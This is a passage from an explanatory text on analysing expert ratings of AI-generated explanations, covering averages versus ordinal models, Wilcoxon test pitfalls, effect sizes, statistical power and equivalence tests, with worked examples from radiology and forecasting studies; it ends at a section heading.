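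Readers can often check whether recoding could reverse a result. If $s_k$ is the number assigned to category $k$ of a five-point scale, the average is

$$\text{average} = s_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5}(s_k - s_{k-1})\,P(Y \ge k)$$

where $P(Y \ge k)$ is the share of ratings in category $k$ or above. Every step $s_k - s_{k-1}$ is positive if the coding keeps the order. So if the treatment has at least as large a share as the baseline at or above every category, no coding can give it a lower average. The example with 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 2, 5 fails this check. All of the first system's ratings are 3 or more, compared with a quarter of the second's, but only the second system has any 5s. To apply the check, readers need the number of ratings in each category, and a paper that reports only averages doesn't provide it.

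### The case for averages

The main argument for averages is that tests based on them work well in practice. Carifio and Perla, in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales* (2008), cite simulations in which the F-test, which extends the t-test to several groups, remained reliable under all but extreme violations of its assumptions. They add that tests using only ranks are more likely to miss real effects. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, also favours tests based on averages and finds them only slightly less sensitive on rating scales than on continuous measurements. Averages are also easy to understand. Most clinicians will understand "4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.7", but few will know what a shift of 0.3 on a latent scale means.

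However, Carifio and Perla's argument concerns scores that add up about eight or more related questions, which few expert studies use. They say that researchers should analyse a single question only "very rarely", but studies of explanations usually ask one question per criterion, such as how clear the text is. Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, cite Carifio and Perla to justify averaging six-point ratings of short restaurant descriptions, although they too asked a single question about each quality. Williams doubts the argument even for sums. Adding up several questions can bring the scores closer to a normal distribution, but it doesn't show whether the steps are equal.

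Williams still doesn't think researchers have to follow Stevens's rules. A researcher who has coded the answers 1 to 4 may not care whether other codes would give a different result. The t-test's mathematical assumptions concern how the data are distributed, not whether the steps between ratings are equal. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores often led to fruitful results.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing differences in average *ratings* with differences in *quality*. The simulations support the claim that a t-test can usually determine whether two average ratings differ. They don't show that a higher average rating means higher quality, because that also depends on how experts turn quality into numbers. Liddell and Kruschke focus on quality in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). They assume that a continuous opinion lies behind each rating and show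 that comparing averages can then produce false positives, miss real differences or reverse them. They also warn that analyzing averages provides no sure way to detect these errors.

### Skewed differences

Urbano objects to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because it assumes that paired differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when neither system is better, not because it subtracts ratings. Researchers often choose the test because their data look skewed, which is the situation it handles worst. He found that about half of the 25 textbooks do not mention the assumption.

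Paired ratings of explanations can easily have lopsided differences. Suppose a new system makes three quarters of explanations slightly clearer, gaining one point each, but invents a finding in the other quarter, losing three points each. The average difference is zero. With 400 cases in exactly these proportions, the t-test gives p = 1, but the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.02 in favour of the new system, because the 300 small gains make up 56% of the rank total. With 100 cases, the gains make up nearly the same share, but p is 0.24. Collecting more cases makes the problem worse, because the share stays above half while its chance variation shrinks.

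Urbano measured this with simulated data in which the true average difference was zero. For each distribution and sample size, he drew 100,000 samples and counted how often each test gave p below 0.05, which should happen about 5% of the time.

| Simulated differences | Pairs | t-test | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Asymmetric | 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| Discrete and symmetric | 50 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
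| Discrete and symmetric | 500 | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The t-test improves with larger samples because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent differences is approximately normal even if the differences themselves are not. No similar theorem implies that the Wilcoxon test improves with larger samples.

The results for discrete data matter for rating scales because these scales allow only a few values. The difference between two five-point ratings can take only nine values, from −4 to +4. In a further set of simulations, Urbano included a search-engine score with only eleven possible differences. With 50 or more pairs, the false positive rates of both tests stayed between 4.7% and 5.0%. A coarse scale is therefore not much of a problem for either test as long as the differences are symmetric.

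Urbano set his levels of skew using 53,703 comparisons between search systems from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. At about the median level, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was 6.1% with 50 pairs and 15.6% with 500. At a level that about a quarter of the comparisons exceeded, the rate was 9.2% with 50 pairs and 45.2% with 500. If expert ratings were similarly skewed, the rate would be mildly inflated in a typical study with a few dozen cases and seriously inflated in one that pooled several hundred pairs.

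These data imitate search-engine scores, so expert ratings may not resemble them. Differences between paired expert ratings could be more skewed than those in the simulated data when the baseline already scores well, because a treatment compared with a baseline rating of 4 on a five-point scale can gain at most one point but lose up to three. Researchers can see the skew by counting how often each difference occurs, but few papers report that count.

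Urbano does not recommend the t-test for every case, because it is less reliable with small and very skewed samples, which expert studies often produce. At a level of skew that only about 1% of the search comparisons exceeded, the test's false positive rate was 7.5% with 50 pairs and 13.6% with five.

### What a Wilcoxon test can still show

The Wilcoxon test is valid for a narrower null hypothesis, that the treatment changes nothing about how experts rate. If that is true, the labels "baseline" and "treatment" are arbitrary within each pair, so a difference of +2 is as likely as one of −2, and the differences are symmetric around zero whatever the distribution of the ratings. This also answers part of Syiem and Velloso's objection. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of a difference under any coding, so unequal steps can't produce extra false positives under this hypothesis. Unequal steps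 do affect which departures from the hypothesis the test is likely to detect, as the example with eight cases shows.

Two earlier studies concluded that the Wilcoxon test controls false positives well in search evaluation. Urbano suggests they may have reached this conclusion because their simulations drew both systems' scores from the same model, which makes the system labels arbitrary.

A small p-value from a Wilcoxon test is therefore evidence that the treatment changed the ratings. This is correct in the example with 400 cases, since the new system changed the rating in every case. But it would be wrong to write that the new system "scored significantly higher", because its average was the same. A hospital would probably care more about the quarter of explanations with invented findings than about either p-value.

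A researcher who wants to claim that the average rating rose needs a test of averages, and must defend the assumption that the steps between adjacent ratings are equal. A sign test supports a claim that the treatment was rated higher in more cases than it was rated lower. The researcher should choose the claim before seeing the p-values.

### A model with thresholds

Both papers recommend that researchers use explicit statistical models more often. Urbano wants models that separate several sources of variation at once, but doesn't specify their exact form. Syiem and Velloso recommend the cumulative link mixed model, which uses the order of the categories without assuming equal steps between them.

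The model assumes that each expert forms a continuous impression of quality that nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call this a latent variable. For rater $r$ and item $i$, with $x = 0$ for the baseline and $x = 1$ for the treatment, write the impression as

$$Y^*_{rix} = \eta_{rix} + \varepsilon_{rix}, \qquad \eta_{rix} = \beta x + u_r + v_i + (a_r + b_i)x$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect of the treatment, $u_r$ is the rater's general leniency and $v_i$ is how well explanations of this item tend to score. The terms $a_r$ and $b_i$ let the treatment effect vary by rater and by item, as in the earlier formula for paired differences. The remaining variation, $\varepsilon$, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

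Four thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, divide the impressions into five ratings. An expert gives a 1 if the impression is at or below $\tau_1$, a 2 if it lies between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on. The distances between thresholds can differ, so an expert may move readily from 3 to 4 but reserve 5 for exceptional texts. The probability of a rating of $k$ or lower is then

$$P(Y \le k) = P(\eta + \varepsilon \le \tau_k) = P(\varepsilon \le \tau_k - \eta) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta)$$

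where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution at or below $z$. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each single rating:

$$P(Y = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \eta)$$

The second term is 0 for the lowest category, and the first term is 1 for the highest. The software estimates the thresholds, the effect and the variances of the rater and item terms by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. It uses only the order of the categories, so coding the top one as 5 or 9 gives the same result.

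"Cumulative" refers to the probabilities of a rating of $k$ or lower, and "link" to the function that connects them to the latent scale. "Mixed" means the model combines fixed effects such as $\beta$ with random effects for raters and items. Some researchers use a logistic distribution instead of the normal one. The exponential of $\beta$ is then an odds ratio, the factor by which the treatment multiplies the odds of a rating above any threshold.

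One of Syiem and Velloso's worked examples uses ratings from 30 people who followed exercise videos on a screen whose height was fixed, adjusted manually or adjusted automatically. They estimate that manual adjustment raised perceived physical demand by 0.76 latent units compared with automatic adjustment (p = 0.008). People's general tendency to give high or low ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, nearly twice the effect. The model includes the equivalent of $u_r$ but not $a_r$, so it assumes that the change in height control affects everyone equally. In an expert study, a model without $a_r$ would again count one specialist's strong preference as new evidence with each patient.

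### The same improvement near the top of the scale

The model also shows why gains look smaller when the baseline is already good. Suppose that, for an average rater and item (all random terms at zero), 10%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 15% of the baseline's ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first threshold is then −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. The other thresholds, from the cumulative shares of 25%, 55% and 85%, are −0.67, 0.13 and 1.04.

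If the treatment raises the latent impression by 0.3 standard deviations, the share of 1s becomes the share of a standard normal distribution below −1.28 − 0.3 = −1.58, which is 5.7%. The same calculation gives the shares of the other categories, and the table repeats it for a baseline with mostly 4s and 5s.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling baseline | 10% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 3.25 |
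| After a shift of 0.3 | 5.7% | 10.8% | 26.6% | 33.8% | 23.1% | 3.58 |
| High baseline | 1% | 2% | 7% | 30% | 60% | 4.46 |
| After a shift of 0.3 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 71.0% | 4.63 |

The average rises by 0.33 points from the middling baseline and by 0.17 from the high one, although the latent improvement is the same. This is a ceiling effect. Experts who would already have given a 5 can't go higher, so their ratings stay the same.

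If a new method raised clarity by 0.17 points and completeness by 0.33, it might have improved both equally, rather than completeness twice as much, because clarity may have started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise. In the second round of the mouth cancer study, one system's average accuracy was already 4.78 out of 5, which left little room for a higher rating.

The smaller gain is still correct, because fewer ratings change near the ceiling. A hospital may care more about how many explanations move from "acceptable" to "good" than about a shift in an unobserved opinion, and the table of shares shows this directly.

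### Assumptions of the model

The cumulative link model drops the assumption of equal steps between ratings but adds others. In its standard form, it assumes that the latent impressions have the same spread for both systems. Suppose the treatment in the high-baseline example has the same latent average as the baseline but is less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Its average rating would fall from 4.46 to about 4.20, because the top of the scale limits the ratings of its best explanations but the worst ones still get low ratings. A t-test could lead us to conclude that the treatment is worse. A standard cumulative link model would lead to the same mistake about the latent average, since it can fit the lower ratings only by shifting that average down. Syiem and Velloso describe an extension that estimates a separate spread for each condition.

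The latent scale has no natural unit, and the researcher chooses the normal distribution. If the spreads differ, stretching one part of the scale more than another can reverse which system has the higher latent average, just as recoding the ratings can reverse which has the higher average rating. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), a paper on survey answers, notes that ordinal models have similar problems when researchers use them to compare means. The model is still less arbitrary than assuming that the steps between ratings are equal, provided its own assumptions fit the data.

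Researchers also have to assume that the treatment shifts impressions by the same amount at every threshold, which in the logistic version is called proportional odds. A treatment that turns many 1s into 2s without producing any more 5s would violate this assumption. Researchers can test the assumption. They can also relax it by estimating a separate effect at each threshold, which requires more data. To use the formula above, they must also assume that all raters share the same distances between thresholds. An expert who never gives a 5, however good the text, would violate that assumption.

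The model needs the original ratings, so it can't use scores that researchers have averaged over experts or combined with weights, as *Explainable Innovation Engine* did. The exercise study had analysed weighted scores, so Syiem and Velloso used its unweighted ratings instead. The model could estimate only some of the thresholds from these ratings because nobody had used the lowest categories of the 11-point scale.

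### Whether the choice changes the conclusion

Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed a study that compared four ways of learning a puzzle in virtual reality. The original analyses of variance had found no significant differences on any of nine questions about workload. The cumulative link models gave p = 0.019 for physical demand and p = 0.037 for stress when comparing one of the methods with active practice. This is weak evidence that the original analysis missed something. Nine questions with three comparisons each produce 27 p-values, and one or two would be below 0.05 by chance if there were no differences. For physical demand, a rank test that doesn't assume equal steps also found no significant difference between the two groups.

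A much larger dataset gives a better idea of how often the choice of test matters. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) collected 4,832 ratings of television captions on a seven-point scale from 216 viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. They first analysed the ratings as ordinary numbers, with random terms for viewers and videos, then refitted the main models as cumulative link mixed models. Their findings were "generally unchanged", but the corrected p-value moved from 0.056 to 0.018 in one test, of whether the combined effect of caption source and delay differed between groups of viewers. Ceilings and uneven steps in a rating scale can most distort comparisons like this one, between the sizes of several effects.

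The two approaches will usually agree in a simple comparison of two systems when plenty of ratings fall away from the ends of the scale. If they disagree, the reader should look at the share of ratings in each category before trusting either p-value.

Neither approach solves the problem of very few raters. In the kidney-stone study, a cumulative link mixed model would have to estimate from three specialists how much specialists in general differ in their preference for the treatment. The estimate could easily be zero, and the model would then treat the specialists as if they all had the same preference. The standard R output makes this worse by using the normal distribution for its p-values. A 95% interval calculated the same way extends only 1.96 standard errors to either side, compared with 4.30 in the t-test on the three specialists.

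Bayesian versions of the model can carry this uncertainty through to the result (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019, provide a tutorial). The researcher must state in advance, as a probability distribution, how much raters might differ. Three raters provide too little data to correct that assumption much, so the width of the final interval depends heavily on it. The researcher should therefore report the result under several of these assumptions, or limit the conclusion to the three specialists who gave the ratings.

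## Statistical significance and the size of a difference: explanations of radiology reports

A suitable test can show that experts rate one kind of explanation higher without showing how much higher. For example, *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports p-values below 0.001 for each of three radiologists.

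A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Doctors who suspect one usually order a scan, and a radiologist describes the result in a report. The wording can leave doubt. For example, "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level" doesn't rule out a clot in the smaller arteries further out. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, PECertainty, to classify the concluding paragraph of each report as definitely negative, probable or definitely positive. They had 173 reports and kept 35 for testing.

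They then compared two ways of explaining a classification, both of which mark words in the report, with primary clues in dark red and secondary clues in light red. For the first, they gave GPT-3.5, an older and much larger model from OpenAI, the paragraph and its label and asked it to pick out the clues. For the second, they applied a method called integrated gradients to PECertainty. This method changes a neutral input step by step into the real text and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word along the way. Neither method produces new text, so these are not strictly explanations, but the rating design is the same.

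Three radiologists rated the marked words from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Liu and colleagues ran a separate Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each radiologist, and all three favoured GPT-3.5, with p-values of 0.0007, 0.00005 and 0.00006. (The abstract mentions a t-test, but the methods section and the results table name the Wilcoxon test.)

The p-values are strong evidence that each of the three raters preferred the language model's clues on reports like these, although three raters are too few to show much about radiologists in general. The p-values don't show how large the preference was in points, or whether it came from the choice of words or from how the clues looked on the page.

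### How large the preference was

The main text gives the test statistic W and the p-value for each radiologist, but not the average ratings or the number of reports rated. The distributions of the ratings are in a supplement. A note above the table states that a smaller W indicates a larger difference, which is only partly true. W is the smaller of the two rank sums, so if every difference favours the same system, W is 0 whether the gains are one point or three. W also tends to grow with the number of cases.

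The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation removes the effect of the number of cases. van Doorn and colleagues describe it as a common effect size for this test. It is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total:

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

It is 1 if every nonzero difference favours the treatment, 0 if the rank sums are equal and −1 if every nonzero difference favours the baseline. If the treatment has the larger rank sum, W is the smaller one and $n$ is the number of nonzero differences, the formula becomes

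$$r = 1 - \frac{4W}{n(n+1)}$$

The ten invented differences in the first section had rank sums of 17.5 and 3.5, so $r$ = 14/21 = 0.67.

We can work out the number of nonzero differences in the radiology study from W and p. The researchers used SciPy, and we assume that it dropped the zeros and used the normal approximation with a correction for ties, as it usually does by default with tied ratings. If all ratings were also whole numbers, each remaining difference is one, two or three points in size, and we can check which combinations give the published results.

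For the second radiologist, only one combination of differences fits W = 3.5 and p = 0.0000517. It has 22 nonzero differences, of which six are one point, eight are two points and eight are three points. The one-point differences each have rank 3.5, which equals W, so exactly one of them went against the language model. The expected rank sum is 126.5, with a standard deviation of 30.39 after correcting for ties. W is 4.05 standard deviations below the expected value, which gives the published p to all three digits.

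For eight reports, this radiologist rated the language model's clues three points higher than the integrated-gradients clues. On a scale from 1 to 4, that means the language model's clues were rated 4 (excellent) and the integrated-gradients clues 1 (poor). These ratings are more informative than the p-value.

The third radiologist's results are consistent with 23 nonzero differences, whose sizes could be combined in three ways. The first radiologist's results are consistent with 19 if the published p-value of 0.0007 was rounded, and several combinations of sizes are possible there too.

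| | W | p | Nonzero differences | Rank-biserial correlation | Average nonzero difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 12.5 | 0.0007 | 19 | 0.87 | 1.5 to 1.9 points |
| Radiologist 2 | 3.5 | 0.00005 | 22 | 0.97 | 2.0 points |
| Radiologist 3 | 9.0 | 0.00006 | 23 | 0.93 | 1.6 to 2.1 points |

The last column leaves out every report for which a radiologist gave both methods the same rating. The second radiologist's differences add up to 44 points. The third radiologist rated the two methods differently on 23 reports, so the study must have included at least that many. If it included exactly 23, the second radiologist's average gain was 1.9 points. If the researchers used the 35 test reports, it was 1.3 points, and if they used all 173 reports, it was 0.25. W, p and the rank-biserial correlation are the same in all three cases because the calculation ignores reports with equal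 ratings.

The 35 test reports seem the most natural choice. With them, the second radiologist's average gain would be 1.26 points (95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7), which is large on a scale with only three steps.

The rank-biserial correlation measures how consistently the differences favour one system. It would be 1 if the treatment gained one point on every case, but also if it gained one point on a single case and tied on all the others. Another common measure, the standardised mean difference, divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. It would be about 1.0 for the second radiologist with 35 reports. It mixes size with consistency, because the same average gain produces a larger value when the gains vary less.

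To judge the size of a preference, readers need the average difference in scale points, with its confidence interval, and the number of cases in which the treatment was rated higher, the same and lower. Both are easy to calculate from the ratings and fit in one line of a table.

### Better words or fewer words

Even a large difference in ratings doesn't show what the radiologists liked. Liu and colleagues treated the quarter of words with the highest integrated-gradients scores as primary clues and the next quarter as secondary clues, so the method marked about half of every paragraph. In a paragraph of 40 words, it would colour about 20 even if a single phrase such as "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" was enough, whereas the language model could stop after that phrase.

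The radiologists may have preferred the language model because it chose more relevant words, marked fewer words, or marked whole phrases instead of scattered words. Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists may find a map of scores for every word less intuitive, which partly attributes the preference to the form of the explanations. With another cut-off, such as the top 10% of words, integrated gradients might have received much better ratings without any change to the method.

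The researchers could separate the effect of word choice from the effect of format by having both methods mark the same number of words and extending each mark to the whole phrase. They could also show each method's words in both formats, which would give four versions of every report. The choice of words would matter if raters preferred the language model's words in both formats, and the format would matter if they preferred the tidier one whichever method had chosen the words.

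Written explanations differ in form most obviously in their length. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of film recommendations that a language model wrote from prompts containing different information about the user and the recommendation system. They chose five of these prompts and 20 explanations from each, and 216 members of the public rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". Each participant saw explanations from only one prompt.

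Longer explanations received higher ratings, and so did explanations that were harder to read. The Spearman rank correlation between word count and rating was 0.458, on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants gave the highest average rating, 3.63, to explanations from a prompt with no information about the user's viewing history or how the system worked. The language model had to invent any details about either, so the accuracy of those details can't account for the high ratings.

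However, the correlation doesn't show that adding words raises ratings. The baseline prompt produced by far the shortest explanations, about 28 words on average, and also the lowest average rating, 3.12, compared with 3.49 or more for the other four. If the 20 baseline explanations had been both the shortest and the lowest rated, and length had made no difference among them or among the other 80, the correlation would still have been 0.48. The real groups probably overlapped, and length may have had some effect within them, but most of the correlation could come from one prompt that differed in content as well as length.

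The participants were not experts, and busy specialists may prefer short texts. In the radiology study, the method that marked more words received the lower ratings. Researchers therefore can't assume that extra length always raises ratings, or correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

Researchers can control length in advance. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) limited every explanation in *From XAI to Stories* to 200 words and six bullet points, partly because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers. A limit doesn't make the lengths equal, so researchers should still report the average length for each system. A better check is a third condition in which the baseline system has to write as much as the treatment. Adjusting for length after collecting the ratings is less reliable, because an explanation that mentions a second possible diagnosis needs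 more words to do so, and the adjustment could remove part of a real improvement.

### A similar p-value for a gap of 0.16 points

Lukassen and colleagues also found a small p-value, but a much smaller difference than the radiology study did. They asked language models to explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In some conditions the models received scores showing how much each input, such as the previous week's use, had contributed to the forecast. The scores came from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. In the baseline condition the models received no scores.

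Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the study's 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. One was "expert relevancy", or how useful the text would be to a machine learning specialist, but no specialists rated the explanations. On this criterion, the explanations averaged 3.94 with LIME, 3.97 with SHAP and 3.78 with neither (the baseline). The 0.16-point difference between LIME and the baseline is about what we would see if one explanation in six scored a point higher.

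The difference among the three conditions was statistically significant, even after a correction for testing several criteria. The researchers report an omega-squared of 0.02, which means condition accounted for about 2% of the variance in the scores. With the 594 explanations in this comparison, an effect of that size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The researchers found no significant difference on the other three criteria.

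The first radiologist's p-value, 0.0007, is almost the same, but that radiologist's nonzero differences averaged at least 1.5 points. The p-values are similar because the second study had many more ratings. In a paired t-test, for example, t grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so any average gain above zero becomes significant with enough pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, an average gain of 0.16 is not significant with 100 pairs, but it is significant at the 0.05 level with about 150 pairs and at the 0.001 level with about 425.

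Lukassen and colleagues describe the effect as small. They report that the choice of language model accounted for 50% of the variance in expert relevancy, 25 times as much as this effect. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.45 and the smallest model, Llama-3, averaged 3.39. Part of DeepSeek-R1's lead may come from its role as one of the two judges, because language models tend to favour their own texts. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this bias.

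The p-value of 0.001 also rests on the assumption that the explanations are independent. All 660 are about the same three weeks in the same household, so the study provides little evidence about whether the gap would appear for other weeks or households.

### Power and exaggerated estimates

Most expert studies have far fewer than 594 ratings, and they are more likely to miss a small difference than to make too much of it. A short calculation shows how many cases a study needs. Suppose the true average difference is $\delta$ and the standard error is $s_D/\sqrt{n}$. A result is significant if the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed averages vary around $\delta$, and 80% of them are higher than $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. For a power of 80%, $\delta$ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

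$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\, s_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, a study needs about 196 pairs to detect a true gain of 0.2 points and about 32 to detect one of 0.5. The t-test needs about two more in each case, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. The pairs must be independent, so 66 cases each rated by three experts don't count as 198 pairs.

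When several people rate each text on an ordinal scale, no simple formula gives the power, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used thousands of real ratings, mostly by online workers, of computer-written texts to estimate how much raters and items typically vary. They then simulated comparisons between two systems with a known difference and counted how often each analysis gave p below 0.05. They ran 100 simulated studies for each combination of settings, so their estimates of power have a standard error of up to five percentage points.

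Howcroft and Rieser treated 0.46 standard deviations on the latent scale as a reasonably large difference, because nine of the 12 differences they had estimated between real systems were smaller. With 100 items per system and three ratings per text, analysing the ratings as ordinary numbers gave less than 80% power to detect this difference, unless raters and items varied unusually little. An ordinal model reached 80%, and it performed about as well with 50 items as the numerical analysis did with 100. They conclude that most published evaluations are too small to detect typical differences between systems.

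The advantage of the ordinal model may be smaller in practice, because the researchers used the same kind of model to generate the simulated ratings. The simulations are also optimistic for expert studies, because they used far more participants than such studies usually have. Each simulated participant rated only 25 texts, so 100 items per system with three ratings per text required 24 participants.

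Howcroft and Rieser also recommend reducing the noise in the ratings. When researchers collected new ratings for one of the datasets with more detailed instructions, the raters agreed with each other more. If better instructions reduced the standard deviation of the paired differences from 1 to 0.7, the number of pairs needed to detect a gain of 0.2 would fall from 196 to 96.

Low power also affects studies that find a significant difference. With 20 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.22. If the true gain is 0.2, power is about 15%. To be significant, the observed gain must exceed 1.96 × 0.22, or about 0.44. That is more than twice the true gain, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

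| Pairs | Power for a true gain of 0.2 | Smallest significant gain | Average of the significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 29% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 52% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 196 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

With 20 pairs, the significant gains average 0.55, nearly three times the true value, and about one significant result in 70 is in the wrong direction. With 196 pairs, the exaggeration falls to about 13%.

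This does no harm if researchers publish every result, because the low estimates balance the high ones. But researchers are more likely to publish a new method when it has beaten the baseline significantly, so readers mostly see the high estimates. A team that tries six prompts on 20 cases each and reports only the best one has the same problem within a single study. Anyone planning a follow-up should assume a smaller gain than the published one. If the first study found a gain of 0.55 and the second team plans for the same gain, they will collect about 26 pairs and have less than 20% power to detect the true gain of 0.2.

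Selecting for significance is much less of a problem for the radiology results. If the study used the 35 test reports, the second radiologist's average gain of 1.26 points is almost three times the smallest gain that would have been significant, so the selection can't have exaggerated it much.

### The smallest difference that matters

To calculate power, researchers must choose a value for $\delta$. They often use the gain they expect or the one an earlier study found. A better choice is the smallest gain that would change a decision, because a study that can detect that gain will be informative whatever the result.

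The importance of a difference in average rating is hard to judge from scale points. A gain of 0.2 could mean that one explanation in five improves by one point or that one in fifteen improves by three. The first might be barely noticeable if the improvement is from 4 to 5, while the second could remove most of the dangerous errors. It is often easier to choose a threshold, such as the lowest rating at which a doctor could use the explanation without correcting it, and ask how many more explanations would have to reach it for the difference to matter.

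Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 explanations a month and a doctor needs six minutes to correct an unusable one. If running the new system takes ten hours of staff time a month, it saves time only by preventing more than 100 corrections. The smallest difference that matters is therefore ten percentage points in the share of usable explanations. These figures will be rough, but another hospital can replace them with its own.

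If no such calculation is possible, researchers can ask experts to compare pairs of explanations and say whether one is better by enough to matter in their work. They can then estimate the smallest meaningful difference by averaging the differences in ratings for the pairs where one explanation is only just better by enough to matter. Experts may disagree about which differences matter as much as they do about the ratings, so researchers should report the range of answers as well as the average.

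Lukassen and colleagues compared a plain request for an explanation with a method that generates several drafts and combines them. The combined explanations scored 4.44 on average, compared with 4.35 for the plain request, but required generating seven times as much text. The researchers suggest that such a small gain might be worthwhile for medical or financial explanations but not for routine automated reports.

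Conventional labels for the size of a difference can't replace a judgement about whether it matters. Lukassen and colleagues, like many researchers, call a standardised difference between 0.2 and 0.5 small and one above 0.8 large. These labels are based on the difference relative to the spread of the scores, not on what a doctor would do differently, so a "small" reduction in the number of missed clots could matter more than a "large" improvement in style. Researchers also need to choose the smallest meaningful difference before they see the ratings, since otherwise they can choose one that their result exceeds.

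### Showing that two systems are practically equal

Researchers sometimes hope to find no difference, for example because they could use a cheaper model if its explanations were as good. A nonsignificant result isn't enough to show this. A study with 20 pairs will miss a true gain of 0.2 about 85% of the time, so we would expect a p-value above 0.05 whether or not the gain exists. If a nonsignificant result counted as proof of equality, researchers would be more likely to find two systems equal when they asked fewer experts about fewer cases.

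An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, because the researcher must show that a difference is small. The researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$, usually the smallest difference that matters, and tests the null hypotheses that the treatment is better by at least $\Delta$ and that it is worse by at least $\Delta$. If one-sided tests reject both at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

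In the following invented results, the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the margin is 0.3 points.

| Pairs | Average difference | p for no difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.29 to 0.49 | Undecided |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.22 | Practically equal |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Different, but practically equal |
| 200 | 0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.38 to 0.62 | Different by more than the margin |

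The first two results are nonsignificant and have the same average, but only the second is evidence that the systems are practically equal. The third result is significant, although the difference is too small to matter.

Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation is 1, a study needs about 95 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 points, and about 214 to show it within 0.2 points. The margin is in scale points, so this version of the test also assumes equal steps between ratings. With an ordinal model, a researcher can instead set the margin on the latent scale, or in percentage points for the share of explanations rated above a threshold.

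Published studies often claim that two methods are equal because the difference between them isn't significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude on this basis that SHAP and LIME perform equivalently, and their data support the conclusion. For expert relevancy, the difference is 0.03 points, and the published effect sizes imply a 90% interval from about −0.07 to 0.13, well within a margin of 0.2. The reservation about the three weeks applies here too, because the true interval would be wider if the explanations aren't independent.

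In the radiology study, Liu and colleagues have less support for a similar claim, that PECertainty's classifications are comparable to GPT-3.5's. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, PECertainty scored 0.92 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.0), and GPT-3.5, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.87 (0.71 to 1.0). The test set had only 35 reports, and only six were in the "probable" category. The difference was not significant, but with so few reports the two models could still differ enough to matter in a hospital.

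A Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, can also distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. Van Doorn and colleagues found that data from 395 students were 4.7 times as probable if those who had failed a maths course drank no more alcohol than those who had passed. They call this moderate evidence for no difference. In a study of 31 people with epilepsy, they compared the number of seizures before and during treatment with a drug. The data were 2.5 times as probable if the drug had no effect, and they describe these data as almost perfectly uninformative. The 95% interval for the effect included zero in both cases. A Bayes factor depends on how large the researcher expects any effect to be. In this standard form, it compares that expectation with a difference of exactly zero, so it doesn't show whether a difference is too small to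 matter.

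## When experts disagree: clinicians choosing between two explanations

Experts can choose the better of two explanations instead of scoring each one. This makes disagreement easy to see, because two experts judging the same pair either make the same choice or don't. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, four clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations on three criteria. On two of the criteria, they agreed about individual pairs no more often, or barely more often, than chance would predict.

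### Four clinicians and fifty pairs

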